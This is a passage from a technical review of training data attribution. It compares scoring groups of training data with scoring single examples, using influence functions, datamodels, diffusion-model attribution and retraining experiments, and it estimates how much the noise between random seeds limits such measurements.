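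Using a different kind of score does not solve the problem. The Shapley and Banzhaf values give each document one half in both the redundant pair and the complementary pair, which adds up to the correct total of 1. But they also predict that removing a single document has an effect of one half, when the true effect is 0 for the redundant pair and 1 for the complementary pair. Heidari and colleagues prove more generally that once each unit has a fixed score, the predicted effect of adding or removing it is the same whatever else is in the training set. Recomputing the scores after each change to the data could avoid this limit, but the scores would no longer be a list that one can simply add up.

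Whether two sets of data are redundant can also depend on the stage of training. Heidari and colleagues took arithmetic problems with two to five operators and split the problems of each length into two random halves. They trained models on all 256 combinations of the eight halves, using three seeds for each, and tested them throughout training. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the models learned to solve such problems, when having more of this data determined whether they succeeded. By the end of training, the halves were redundant. For these problems, the best additive model left up to about 66% of the variance between combinations unexplained during training, and about 22% at the end.

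### Datamodels that allow interactions

A linear datamodel can account for redundancy and complementarity between two groups if it includes a term for each pair, but including interactions among more groups quickly requires too many terms. With 24 groups, a model that includes every interaction among up to six of them has about 190,000 coefficients.

The Tensor Network Datamodels that Heidari and colleagues introduced in October 2026 restrict the interactions in a different way. One version predicts the output with a sum of R products,

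Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

where each product runs over all the groups, and zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 if it is not. A complementary pair needs one product, z₁z₂. A redundant pair needs two, because its output is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂). With 24 groups and R = 4, the model has 192 coefficients but can still represent interactions among any number of groups. A second version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

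The main test used a task designed so that some groups of training data were redundant and others complementary. A small transformer had to do three additions in a row, such as 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16, with a code word standing for each number to be added. Two of the code words appeared only in the optional training data, and three interchangeable groups taught each one, so the model needed at least one group from each set of three. The experimenters trained a new transformer for each of up to 1,024 random combinations of the 24 groups, out of nearly 17 million possible, and tested the datamodels on 256 other combinations.

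The table shows the results, averaged over three training seeds. The prediction error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so always guessing the average would give about 1. The last column gives the typical error in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach one code word, measured in the log probability of the correct answer. Every datamodel also adjusted for the number of groups present.

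| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 combinations | Prediction error, 1,024 combinations | Joint-removal error, 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

With 1,024 combinations, the tensor train's prediction error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. The linear datamodel's error varied by only about 0.001 between seeds, so its results were repeatable, but they were inaccurate, and doubling the number of trained models hardly improved them.

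The tensor train had an advantage only when the experimenters removed several groups together. When they removed a single group, it predicted the effect no better than a baseline that used only the number of groups present. There was little effect to predict, because the model could still learn the same code word from two other groups.

A task designed around interactions will show larger gains from modeling them than most real data will. Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on documents that linked five sports with five kinds of music, arranged in ten optional groups of four. As reported earlier, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.579 for the linear datamodel and 0.668 for a single sum-of-products model, which includes interactions. Averaging several sum-of-products models raised R² to 0.734. A model with all pairwise interactions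 scored 0.565, slightly worse than the linear one, probably because it had too many coefficients for the available data.

The improvement from 0.579 to 0.668 is less certain than it looks. Both figures are averages over 15 ways of splitting the same fine-tuned models into fitting and test sets, with standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.084 across splits. Because every split uses the same models, these standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. Only four of the 88 combinations were run with additional seeds, so some of the variance that no datamodel explained may be seed noise. On a news-classification task, simpler datamodels gave more accurate attributions overall.

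Heidari and colleagues also used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed scores and retrained outputs, to show how much information summing can lose. They fitted each datamodel to versions of the addition task with 8 and 12 groups. They then ranked new combinations by the datamodel's own predictions and, separately, by the sum of the Shapley values calculated from it.

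| Datamodel | 8 groups: summed scores (LDS) | 8 groups: direct prediction | 12 groups: summed scores (LDS) | 12 groups: direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Sum of products | 0.282 | 0.571 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.164 |

With eight groups, reducing a nonlinear datamodel to one score per group cut its correlation roughly in half. The pattern held for all three nonlinear models, but all the results come from one training seed, with 20 different samples of combinations to fit. The 12-group results use two seeds and are weak evidence because nearly all the correlations are close to zero. The 12-group test was also difficult because only 8 of the 220 combinations of three groups contained everything the model needed for a given sequence of additions.

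A small example from the paper shows that the loss can be total. Suppose a model succeeds only if its training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values for any pair add up to 1/2, yet four of the six pairs lead to success and two to failure. The LDS over these pairs is undefined because the predictions are all the same, even though each Shapley value is exact.

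### Correcting the influence formula for groups

Fitting a datamodel takes hundreds of training runs, so other researchers have tried to correct the influence formula instead. Koh and colleagues identify two sources of error to correct. Removing a group changes the curvature of the training loss, and the output of interest can be a nonlinear function of the parameters.

Basu and colleagues addressed the first of these. Their second-order term depends on how the group's average curvature compares with the whole training set's, and it grows with the square of the group's share of the data. When the copies of a single example make up a small part of the training set, adding the term multiplies the estimate by 1 + c. The correct factor is 1/(1 − c), and 1 + c is the start of its series, 1 + c + c² + … In the invented case with ten copies, this raises the estimate from 1 to 1.9, while the Newton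 estimate is 10. The correction works best when c is moderate.

In logistic regression on MNIST, the second-order term improved the Pearson correlation with the effects measured by retraining by more than 40% in almost every test that removed over 36% of the training set at random. For groups of images from the same class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. Basu and colleagues then tested a network with two hidden layers. The estimates were too small both with and without the second-order term, and neither set correlated significantly with the actual effects.

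Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, corrected for the curvature of the output. Let u be the sum over the group of H⁻¹∇L(z), with H now the Hessian of the average training loss, N the number of training examples, and H_f the Hessian of the output f. They estimate that removing the group changes f by

(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u.

The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second is a sum over all pairs of examples in the group, and a pair contributes a positive amount if its members shift the output in similar ways. In two-class logistic regression, similar examples therefore usually count as redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels.

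When f is a loss that curves upwards, the second term can't be negative. Removing harmful data then lowers the loss by less than the sum predicts, which may be why Koh and colleagues found no consistent underestimation for such groups. But if f is a linear function of the parameters, like the raw prediction in the example with ten copies, H_f is zero and the correction has no effect. The two corrections therefore address different errors, and neither is complete.

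Heo and colleagues tested their formula on groups of examples chosen to be similar, using six combinations of dataset and model that ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Their formula had the highest Spearman correlation with retraining in all six cases, and improved on ordinary influence functions by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The second-order term from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and adding it to the new formula either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

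They also used the formula to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. With each method, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions, fine-tuned the model on the selection and tested it. The table gives the average score on seven tasks, over five seeds, along with the result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K |
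|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The two influence methods differed only in the interaction term, so the comparison is good evidence that redundancy matters in practice. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, most likely because the top examples resembled each other. But the experiment tested the value of adding data, so it is weaker evidence of how accurately the formula predicts the effect of removing data.

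### Learning to score groups

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, took a different approach. Their method, AirRep, learns from examples of retraining how to score a whole group. It uses a small text-embedding model, which turns each training example and each query into a list of numbers. The score of a group for a query q is

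Σᵢ αᵢ E(q)·E(zᵢ),

where E is the embedding and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Examples with a stronger match to the query, positive or negative, get larger weights. The weight of one example therefore depends on the others in the group, so the scores are not additive.

To train AirRep, the researchers fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, and recorded its loss on test queries. They then trained AirRep to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss. Because seed noise can reverse the order of two subsets with similar losses, they left out pairs whose losses were very close and gave more weight to pairs with clearly different losses.

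AirRep averaged an LDS of 0.262 on four instruction datasets it had not seen, compared with 0.185 for LoGra, the best gradient-based method in the comparison. The advantage ranged from almost nothing on one dataset (0.151 against 0.149) to a large gain on another (0.461 against 0.268).

Sun and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from the way AirRep combines examples. The original embedding model had an average LDS of 0.077. Training it on the retraining results with equal weight on every example raised this to 0.198, and training it with unequal weights raised it to 0.262. Adding such weights to the original embedding model or to LoGra without further training helped only slightly. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from better embeddings and one third from the way of combining examples.

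Because the weights add up to 1, the score is an average over the group rather than a total, so duplicating every example would leave it unchanged. This is reasonable when the copies are redundant, but it means that AirRep scores can't be used to directly compare the effect of removing a large source with that of removing a small one. The LDS doesn't reveal this limitation because all the subsets in each test have the same size. It also doesn't test coherent groups, because the subsets are random.

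## Direct comparisons of group and per-example attribution in deep networks

AirRep needs thousands of fine-tuned models before it can score a group. Summing per-example scores from one trained network takes much less computation, and the simplest way to test what summing gains is to score groups and single examples with the same network and data. Ley and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this kind, with groups of up to 1,024 training examples. They used models ranging from logistic regression to BERT, and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, QNLI and HELOC, a table of credit applications used to predict default.

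### One gradient for many examples

Influence functions and TracIn need the gradient of every training example. Training software computes the gradient of a batch's total loss in one backward pass, but computing a separate gradient for each example takes much more time or memory. Ley and colleagues therefore compute one gradient per group, so n training examples divided into k groups need k gradients instead of n. Most of the saving comes once groups are as large as the largest batch that fits in memory.

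With groups of 1,024, TracIn took 7 seconds on MNIST instead of 311, and 35 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 492. The speedup was smaller for influence functions computed with LiSSA, because much of their running time goes into approximating H⁻¹, which grouping does not make faster.

For TracIn and LiSSA, the group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so the shortcut changes the cost but not the noise. TRAK and a variant called Fisher influence are different, because they estimate curvature from the training gradients themselves. With gᵢ as the gradient of example i, the usual curvature matrix is

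Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

and the grouped version is

Σ_G (Σ_{i∈G} gᵢ)(Σ_{i∈G} gᵢ)ᵀ.

The two matrices are proportional if all groups have the same size and the gradients within each group are identical. Otherwise the grouped matrix is an approximation built from far fewer terms. HELOC has 7,896 training examples, so groups of 256 give about 31 gradient sums for estimating a 16-by-16 matrix.

### How the choice of groups changes the scores

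Ley and colleagues grouped examples either at random or by k-means clustering on each example's raw features, its hidden representation in a trained model, or the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations just before the classification layer. Gradient clusters worked best in the removal tests.

The composition of the groups explains this. Even the highest-scoring random groups of 64 had about as many examples with negative scores as with positive ones, while the highest-scoring gradient cluster of 64 contained only examples with positive scores. Gradient clustering thus produces groups close to the coherent ones in the earlier theory, whereas a random group's high total comes from a small surplus on the positive side.

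For an ordinary classifier, the gradient used for clustering is Wᵀ(p − y), where W holds the last layer's weights, p the predicted probabilities and y the true label. Clusters therefore contain examples with the same label and similar prediction errors. They also depend on the trained model that produced p, so a new seed would change the groups as well as their scores. Groups defined by document or source don't have this problem, because their membership is fixed before training.

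A group's total score can also hide disagreement among its members. Suppose one group has 100 examples that each score 0.01, and another has 50 examples that score 0.52 and 50 that score −0.50. Both groups total 1. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this disagreement as half the variance of the members' scores for the chosen query. They removed random groups, each 1% of the training data, for three models, the largest of which was a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. Groups with more internal variance tended to have larger errors in their summed influence scores.

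In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues split each of 100 random groups of MNIST images into two clusters and compared how the clusters affected each digit class. The clusters' effects were mostly unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03, though in one group they were clearly opposed, at −0.46. Rescaling the two clusters' contributions separately, with a correction for the removed data's curvature, made the predicted effect sizes more accurate. For ResNet-9, the share of variance explained rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

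These figures are high partly because Choi and colleagues compared the scores with a local adjustment to the trained model, like the one Bae and colleagues tested in 2022, rather than with retraining. Such an adjustment has no seed noise. When Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch, summed influence scores correlated strongly with the results on MNIST but hardly at all on the harder of their six combinations of dataset and model. The two experiments used different groups as well as different references, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop. Still, researchers can compute the variance within a group without retraining, and could use it to flag totals that deserve less trust.

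When scores determine payment, data owners also have an incentive to change how their data is grouped. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee et al., 2025) describes "shell company attacks", in which a data owner gains value by splitting one group into several. For example, two owners with interchangeable data each have a Shapley value of one half. If one owner splits their data into two groups that would each be enough alone, all three groups get one third, and that owner's total rises to two thirds.

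### Removing the highest-scoring data

To test the rankings, Ley and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, retrained, and measured how far test accuracy fell. Gradient clusters of 4, 16 and 64 worked about as well as single examples and were much faster to score.

This result is useful for ranking examples with less compute, but it reveals little about noise. Examples with similar gradients get similar TracIn scores from the same model, so ranking clusters would lead to removing many of the same examples as ranking their members. The random errors in the members' scores would also largely carry over to the cluster ranking.

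### Why pruning improved so much

The largest differences came from pruning, which discards the lowest-scoring data. The table gives test accuracy after removing 75% of the training set, with arrows pointing from the per-example result to the group result. The groups had 256 examples for HELOC and 1,024 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | TracIn | Fisher influence | LiSSA influence |
|---|---|---|---|
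| HELOC, logistic regression | 47.9% → 71.6% | 42.5% → 72.6% | 47.9% → 71.6% |
| MNIST | 85.8% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% | 92.6% → 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% → 87.5% | 86.9% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| QNLI | 46.4% → 83.3% | 75.2% → 82.7% | – |

Noise is a poor explanation for accuracies this low, so the comparison is weak evidence that grouping removed a great deal of it. A ranking that consisted of pure noise would keep a random quarter of the data. For QNLI, that would be 12,500 examples, which should be enough to fine-tune BERT to well above chance. QNLI has two possible answers, so 46.4% is no better than chance, and a ranking has to select the wrong data consistently to lower accuracy that far.

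The HELOC results suggest that pruning went wrong because it left examples almost entirely from one class. After 75% pruning with per-example TracIn scores, logistic regression and two neural networks all had an accuracy of 47.9%, with no variation between retrainings. In another HELOC test, with half the data removed, the accuracy was 52.1%, again without variation. The two accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if some models predicted default for every applicant and others for none.

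Heo and colleagues observed such a collapse directly. They used ordinary influence scores to select, from a pool of 5,000 MNIST images, those expected to reduce the test loss most when added, and trained a small network on them. When they selected few images, the images came from only a few digit classes, and the network did worse than one trained on a random selection. Adding their interaction term, which penalises similarity to the images already chosen, restored class variety and gave a lower loss than random selection. The term doesn't average out noise in the scores, so the original failure must have come mainly from choosing redundant data.

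The choice of attribution method also made little difference once Ley and colleagues used groups. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with per-example scores ranged from 74.4% to 86.9%, but all three grouped methods reached 87.5% or 87.6%. This similar accuracy suggests that the scores themselves may contribute little, and that keeping whole clusters may help by producing a more varied sample. The published tables do not include random pruning, which would test this. For now, the pruning gain looks much more like a result of selecting different data than of measuring attribution with less noise.

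### Finding mislabelled examples

Ley and colleagues also flipped some training labels and tested how quickly searching the lowest-scoring data would find them. The table gives the area under the curve of mislabelled examples found against examples checked. Checking in random order would give about 0.5. Each arrow goes from the result for single examples to the result for gradient clusters of 256. The HELOC model is a small neural network.

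| Method | HELOC | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.580 → 0.566 | 0.637 → 0.529 | 0.700 → 0.707 | 0.543 → 0.536 |
| Fisher influence | 0.604 → 0.510 | 0.509 → 0.502 | 0.630 → 0.569 | 0.667 → 0.508 |
| LiSSA influence | 0.650 → 0.620 | 0.640 → 0.534 | 0.656 → 0.685 | 0.501 → 0.512 |
| TRAK | 0.504 → 0.503 | 0.495 → 0.501 | 0.501 → 0.497 | 0.500 → 0.502 |

Grouping clearly helped only LiSSA on CIFAR-10. TracIn on CIFAR-10 and LiSSA on QNLI gained about 0.01, and LiSSA on QNLI remained near chance. Elsewhere, large groups usually made detection worse. All members of a group share one score, so the score can't distinguish correct from flipped labels within a group. On MNIST, TracIn still scored 0.642 with groups of 64, and its score fell only with larger groups.

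The drop for Fisher influence on HELOC probably has a further cause, since it was 0.094, compared with only 0.014 for TracIn and 0.030 for LiSSA on the same data. Of the three methods, only Fisher influence uses a curvature matrix that changes with the groups, and with groups of 256 that matrix was computed from about 31 terms.

TRAK stayed near chance at almost every group size. Ley and colleagues suggest that ten models were too few to average over. If noise was the problem, summing the scores of similar examples did not remove it, which is what the theory predicts when their scores share the same errors.

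### Comparing group scores with retraining in image generators

Removal and pruning tests produce one outcome for a whole ranking, so they don't measure the LOGO effect of any particular group. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) compared group scores with LOGO retraining in diffusion models, which generate an image from random noise by removing the noise step by step.

For CIFAR-10, they trained one model on all ten classes and ten more models that each left out one class. They then generated 2,048 images with the full-data model and asked which class had contributed most to each. For an image x and class k, the reference score is

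ELBO(x; θ) − ELBO(x; θ₋ₖ),

where θ is the full-data model and θ₋ₖ is the model retrained without class k. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model assigns to an image. A large positive score means that the image became less probable when class k was missing.

The full-data model skipped one random class in every epoch so that it received as many updates as the others, which kept differences in training length from affecting the scores. All the models trained for 2,400 epochs. Training and evaluating this oracle, as Murata and colleagues call it, took about 208 hours on one graphics processor.

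The proposed method, GUDA, replaces each retraining with unlearning, a short round of extra training that makes the full-data model behave as if it had been trained without one class. GUDA adds noise to images from that class and trains the model to turn them into similar images from the other nine classes, while keeping the model's predictions for those nine classes close to what they were. In its exact form, this redirection is equivalent to training only on the remaining data. The practical version uses only the ten nearest images, leaves out a correction factor and stops after 20 epochs.

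The comparison included three gradient-based methods that score single images: TRAK, D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS). The last two were designed for diffusion models. Murata and colleagues summed the TRAK and D-TRAK scores within each class and averaged the DAS scores. Every class has 5,000 images, so summing the DAS scores would rank the classes the same way. A simpler baseline used CLIP, a separate model that represents images as lists of numbers, to compare each generated image with training images from each class.

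| Method | Same top class as the oracle | Spearman correlation over ten classes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2.0 hours |
| DAS, averaged | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35.4 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | under a minute |
| GUDA with a different unlearning method | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1.6 hours |
| D-TRAK, summed | 60.9% | 0.258 | 30.5 hours |
| TRAK, summed | 11.8% | 0.030 | 31.0 hours |

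Guessing would find the top class 10% of the time. GUDA beat DAS by only about 22 images out of 2,048, so the main difference between them is how much compute they need. CLIP doesn't use the diffusion model, yet it agreed with the oracle on two images out of three, presumably because removing the ship class, for example, usually does the most damage to a picture of a ship. So much of the agreement in the table may come from recognising what an image shows.

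TRAK and D-TRAK both sum 5,000 scores per class, but only one of them performed close to chance. They differ mainly in which model output they take the gradient of. Summing thousands of scores evidently does not correct for individual scores that measure the wrong thing.

The method of combining scores also mattered. With DAS, averaging all the scores in a class identified the oracle's top class for 71.6% of images. Averaging only the ten highest scores gave 69.3%, the median gave 65.5%, and the single highest score gave 62.5%. This nine-point spread is much larger than the gap between DAS and GUDA. But it is surprisingly small given that the full average uses 5,000 training images and the highest score uses only one, so independent noise in single scores can't have been the main obstacle to finding the top class.

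Other settings had even larger effects. GUDA's agreement fell to 61.0% with 10 epochs of unlearning instead of 20, and DAS's fell to 29.3% with a stronger penalty term. Murata and colleagues tested these settings against the same oracle as the main results, so agreement might not be as good on a new dataset without an oracle.

### What the low rank correlations mean

No method had a Spearman correlation above about 0.27 in the main comparison, even when it usually found the top class. A method that always put the right class first and ordered the other nine at random would have the same average correlation, 3/11 or 0.27. It would also share 48% of its top three classes with the oracle on average, close to GUDA's 47.5%.

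The methods and the oracle therefore agree on little beyond the leading class. The methods may be inaccurate for classes with small effects, or the oracle's own ranking of those classes may be mostly seed noise. For a picture of a ship, the effects of removing frogs and of removing horses may both be close to zero, and a second training run could easily reverse their order.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because Murata and colleagues describe only one retrained model for each missing class. Seed noise in these reduced models affects the ranking, and using many queries doesn't average it out, for the same reason as in an LDS experiment. Seed noise in the full-data model doesn't affect the ranking, since that model's ELBO enters all ten scores for an image equally. Having only ten groups creates a related uncertainty.

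In an appendix to *GUDA*, Murata and colleagues evaluated the same retrained models again with a more direct estimate of log-likelihood, averaged over five seeds. The seeds varied only the random draws used in the measurement, not the training. This estimate and the ELBO gave the same top class for only 68.3% of images, which is less than GUDA's 72.7% agreement with the ELBO oracle. Part of GUDA's agreement may therefore come from using the same ELBO calculation, with the same noise draws, as the oracle.

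GUDA's top-class agreement with the likelihood-based oracle fell to 64.5%, still slightly ahead of DAS at 63.9%. But its Spearman correlation with the oracle fell to 0.187, below CLIP similarity (0.204), DAS (0.236) and D-TRAK (0.260). The claim that GUDA finds the top class held up, but its ranking of the other classes depended on how the experimenters measured the output.

Murata and colleagues came closest to repeating the oracle when they tested imperfect groups. They moved 250 images from each class into other groups, trained new LOGO models without each altered group, and compared all the methods with the new results. GUDA's top-class agreement fell to 67.3%, DAS's to 66.6% and CLIP's to 60.6%. The change in groups could explain the drop, because removing the "ship" group now left 250 ships in the training data. Noise from new random seeds could also have contributed. Comparing the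 original oracle's rankings with the new ones would have put a rough limit on how much the oracle changes between runs.

### The same test with artistic styles

Murata and colleagues repeated the comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text prompts. They fine-tuned it on 400 images in each of 60 artistic styles. For each of 16 of those styles, they also fine-tuned the original model on the other 59. The queries were 320 generated images, 20 for each of the 16 styles, and the prompts described visual features such as brushwork without naming the style.

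Removing a style also removes the prompts that describe it, so the unlearning step needs substitute prompts. GUDA keeps the subject of each prompt and replaces the style description with one for another style, usually a similar one. This version ranked the same style first as retraining did for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing. It took 9 hours, while LOGO retraining took 46.

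The only competitor based on per-example scores was a 2024 method by Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, which unlearns the generated image and then checks which training images the model predicts less well. Summing its scores by style identified the top style only 4.7% of the time. Murata and colleagues gave the method only 20 of the 400 training images in each style to limit computation, so the result is weak evidence against summing in general.

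GUDA's Spearman correlation over the 16 styles was 0.239. A method that always picked the top style correctly and ordered the rest at random would average 0.18, so GUDA captured some of the order below first place. When the replacement style was random instead of similar, the correlation fell to 0.104, though top-style agreement barely changed, at 44.7%.

Starting every run from the same pretrained checkpoint probably reduces seed noise, as it seemed to for BERT and GPT-2. But the oracle then measures only what the fine-tuning images added, and Stable Diffusion may already have learned similar styles in pretraining.

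### The missing comparison between training runs

Ley and colleagues retrained with up to ten seeds after removing data, but their error bars describe the accuracy of the retrained models, not how much the attribution scores would change if they were computed from another model trained on the full data. Murata and colleagues compared several methods using one set of retrained models. Neither study measures rank stability, the agreement between rankings of the same groups from independent training runs.

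Measuring it would require fixing the groups in advance, training several full-data models with different seeds, and computing per-example and group scores from each. The correlation between runs could then be compared at the two levels, as *From Behavior to Provenance* did for models of tabular data. Retraining also needs to be repeated. *LoRIF* averaged each single-example removal over 50 pairs of runs, whereas the *GUDA* oracle uses one run for each missing group. A class is much larger than a text sequence and should need fewer runs, but how many fewer depends on the seed noise in its LOGO effect, which can't be estimated from a single run.

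## The cost and reliability of retraining without a group

Retraining measures a LOGO effect directly, but the reliability of the result depends on the number of repeated runs. Grouping makes repeated runs practical because k groups need only k + 1 training conditions. A researcher with 20 groups can train every condition several times, whereas leaving out each of a million documents separately would require too many conditions to train even once.

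### A budget for 20 sources

Suppose a training set holds one million documents from 20 equally large sources. Training with five seeds on the full set, and on each of the 20 sets that omit one source, takes 105 runs. Suppose also that removing any one source changes the output by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and that the effects of its 50,000 documents are equal and additive. Each document then has an effect of 0.00004σ. The table compares three ways of using the 105 runs.

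| Design | Units measured | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sources, five seeds per condition | all 20 | 0.63σ | 3.2 |
| 20 documents, five seeds per condition | 20 of 1,000,000 | 0.63σ | 0.00006 |
| 104 documents, one run per condition | 104 of 1,000,000 | 1.41σ | 0.00003 |

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used 23,000 GPU hours to train 20 language models with about a billion parameters each, or 1,150 hours per model. At that rate, the 105 runs would take about 121,000 GPU hours, and retraining with each of the million documents left out in turn would take over a billion.

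An uneven split of the runs can be more precise, because every source's effect is measured against the same full-data models. Training 25 full-data models and four models without each source also takes 105 runs, but it lowers the standard error of each effect to 0.54σ, about what seven seeds per condition would give. Comparisons between two sources don't use the full-data models, so they are less precise with four seeds per source than with five. The even split is therefore better for someone who only wants to rank the sources.

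The reuse design, which uses 105 random halves of the sources and a regression, would be even more precise, with a standard error of about 0.22σ if effects are additive. However, it would not measure LOGO effects.

### Seed noise in language models

Interpreting the budget requires a value for σ. Heineman and colleagues varied the initialisation in ten models and the data order in another ten. For cases where such repeats would take too much compute, they proposed using a proxy, the amount a benchmark score moves between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, this checkpoint noise closely tracked the noise from initialisation (R² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86).

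A high R² means that the benchmarks that fluctuate most between checkpoints also vary most between seeds, but the two standard deviations can still differ. Checkpoints from one run share an initialisation and nearly all of their training, so the checkpoint proxy could easily underestimate the variation between seeds.

A rough comparison suggests that noise between seeds is often larger than noise between checkpoints. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.80 points, or 2.0% of the average score. Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise of 1.4% of the score in OLMo 2, another seven-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence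 endings, both kinds of noise were about 0.3%. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, seed noise was more than three times as large as checkpoint noise. These ratios are only a guide because the two models had very different amounts of training. Madaan and colleagues also kept the data order fixed, which leaves out one source of noise.

Fixing one source of randomness may not reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in validation loss for models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each setting. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. If the variances from the two sources added, the standard deviation with both varying would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the noise, although five runs give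 only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

This is another reason to expect that pairing runs by seed will do little to reduce noise when a whole source is removed. Removing the source changes the sequence of batches, and that change alone may bring back most of the noise.

Some runs also go badly wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If a fifth of runs were outliers, as at that size, about two-thirds of five-seed sets would contain at least one. A researcher should therefore decide in advance what would exclude a run, and inspect the loss curves before averaging.

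### The smallest effect that a number of runs can detect

With R runs in each arm, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size

2.8 × σ × √(2/R).

The table applies this formula to the checkpoint noise that Heineman and colleagues report for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of the model's score, so a figure of 3.7% means about 1.9 points for a model that scores 50. HumanEval tests programming and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

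| Benchmark | Checkpoint noise | 1 run per arm | 5 runs per arm | 20 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Average of all tasks | 1.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 49% | 22% | 11% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 61% | 27% | 14% |

These thresholds are probably optimistic, given how the proxy compares with real seed noise. They also assume the researcher knows σ. Five runs per arm are too few to estimate it well, but the researcher could get a good estimate by pooling the spread within all 21 conditions.

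Testing 20 sources raises the threshold further. If no source had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would flag one of them on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a stricter test for each source, which raises the smallest detectable effect from about 1.8σ to 2.4σ with five seeds per condition.

Changing the measured output can help more than adding seeds. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. For GSM8K, the spread of scores among models trained on 25 corpora rose from 1.2 to 7.0 times the checkpoint noise. Matching that gain with accuracy would take about 34 times as many seeds, provided that removing a source affects both measures in proportion. This condition is uncertain, because a model can give a correct solution more probability without solving more problems.

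Changes in a benchmark average are also much easier to detect than changes in the single outputs that attribution usually tries to explain. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy on the whole test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, but the classifier got one test image right in 36% of runs and another in 61%. By the formula above, the smallest change that five runs per arm could detect is 0.27 points in overall accuracy, compared with about 85 points in the chance of classifying the first image correctly.

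Language models show a similar contrast. In *PolyPythias*, average accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate (Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Evidence that a source reliably affects a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that it reliably affects any particular answer.

### Data effects that exceed the noise

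Some changes to training data have effects well above these thresholds. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing documents from two web corpora, for models of two sizes. They trained 36 models from scratch on 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using three seeds for each of the 12 combinations. Their own method kept the 20% of documents whose vocabulary best matched seven target benchmarks.

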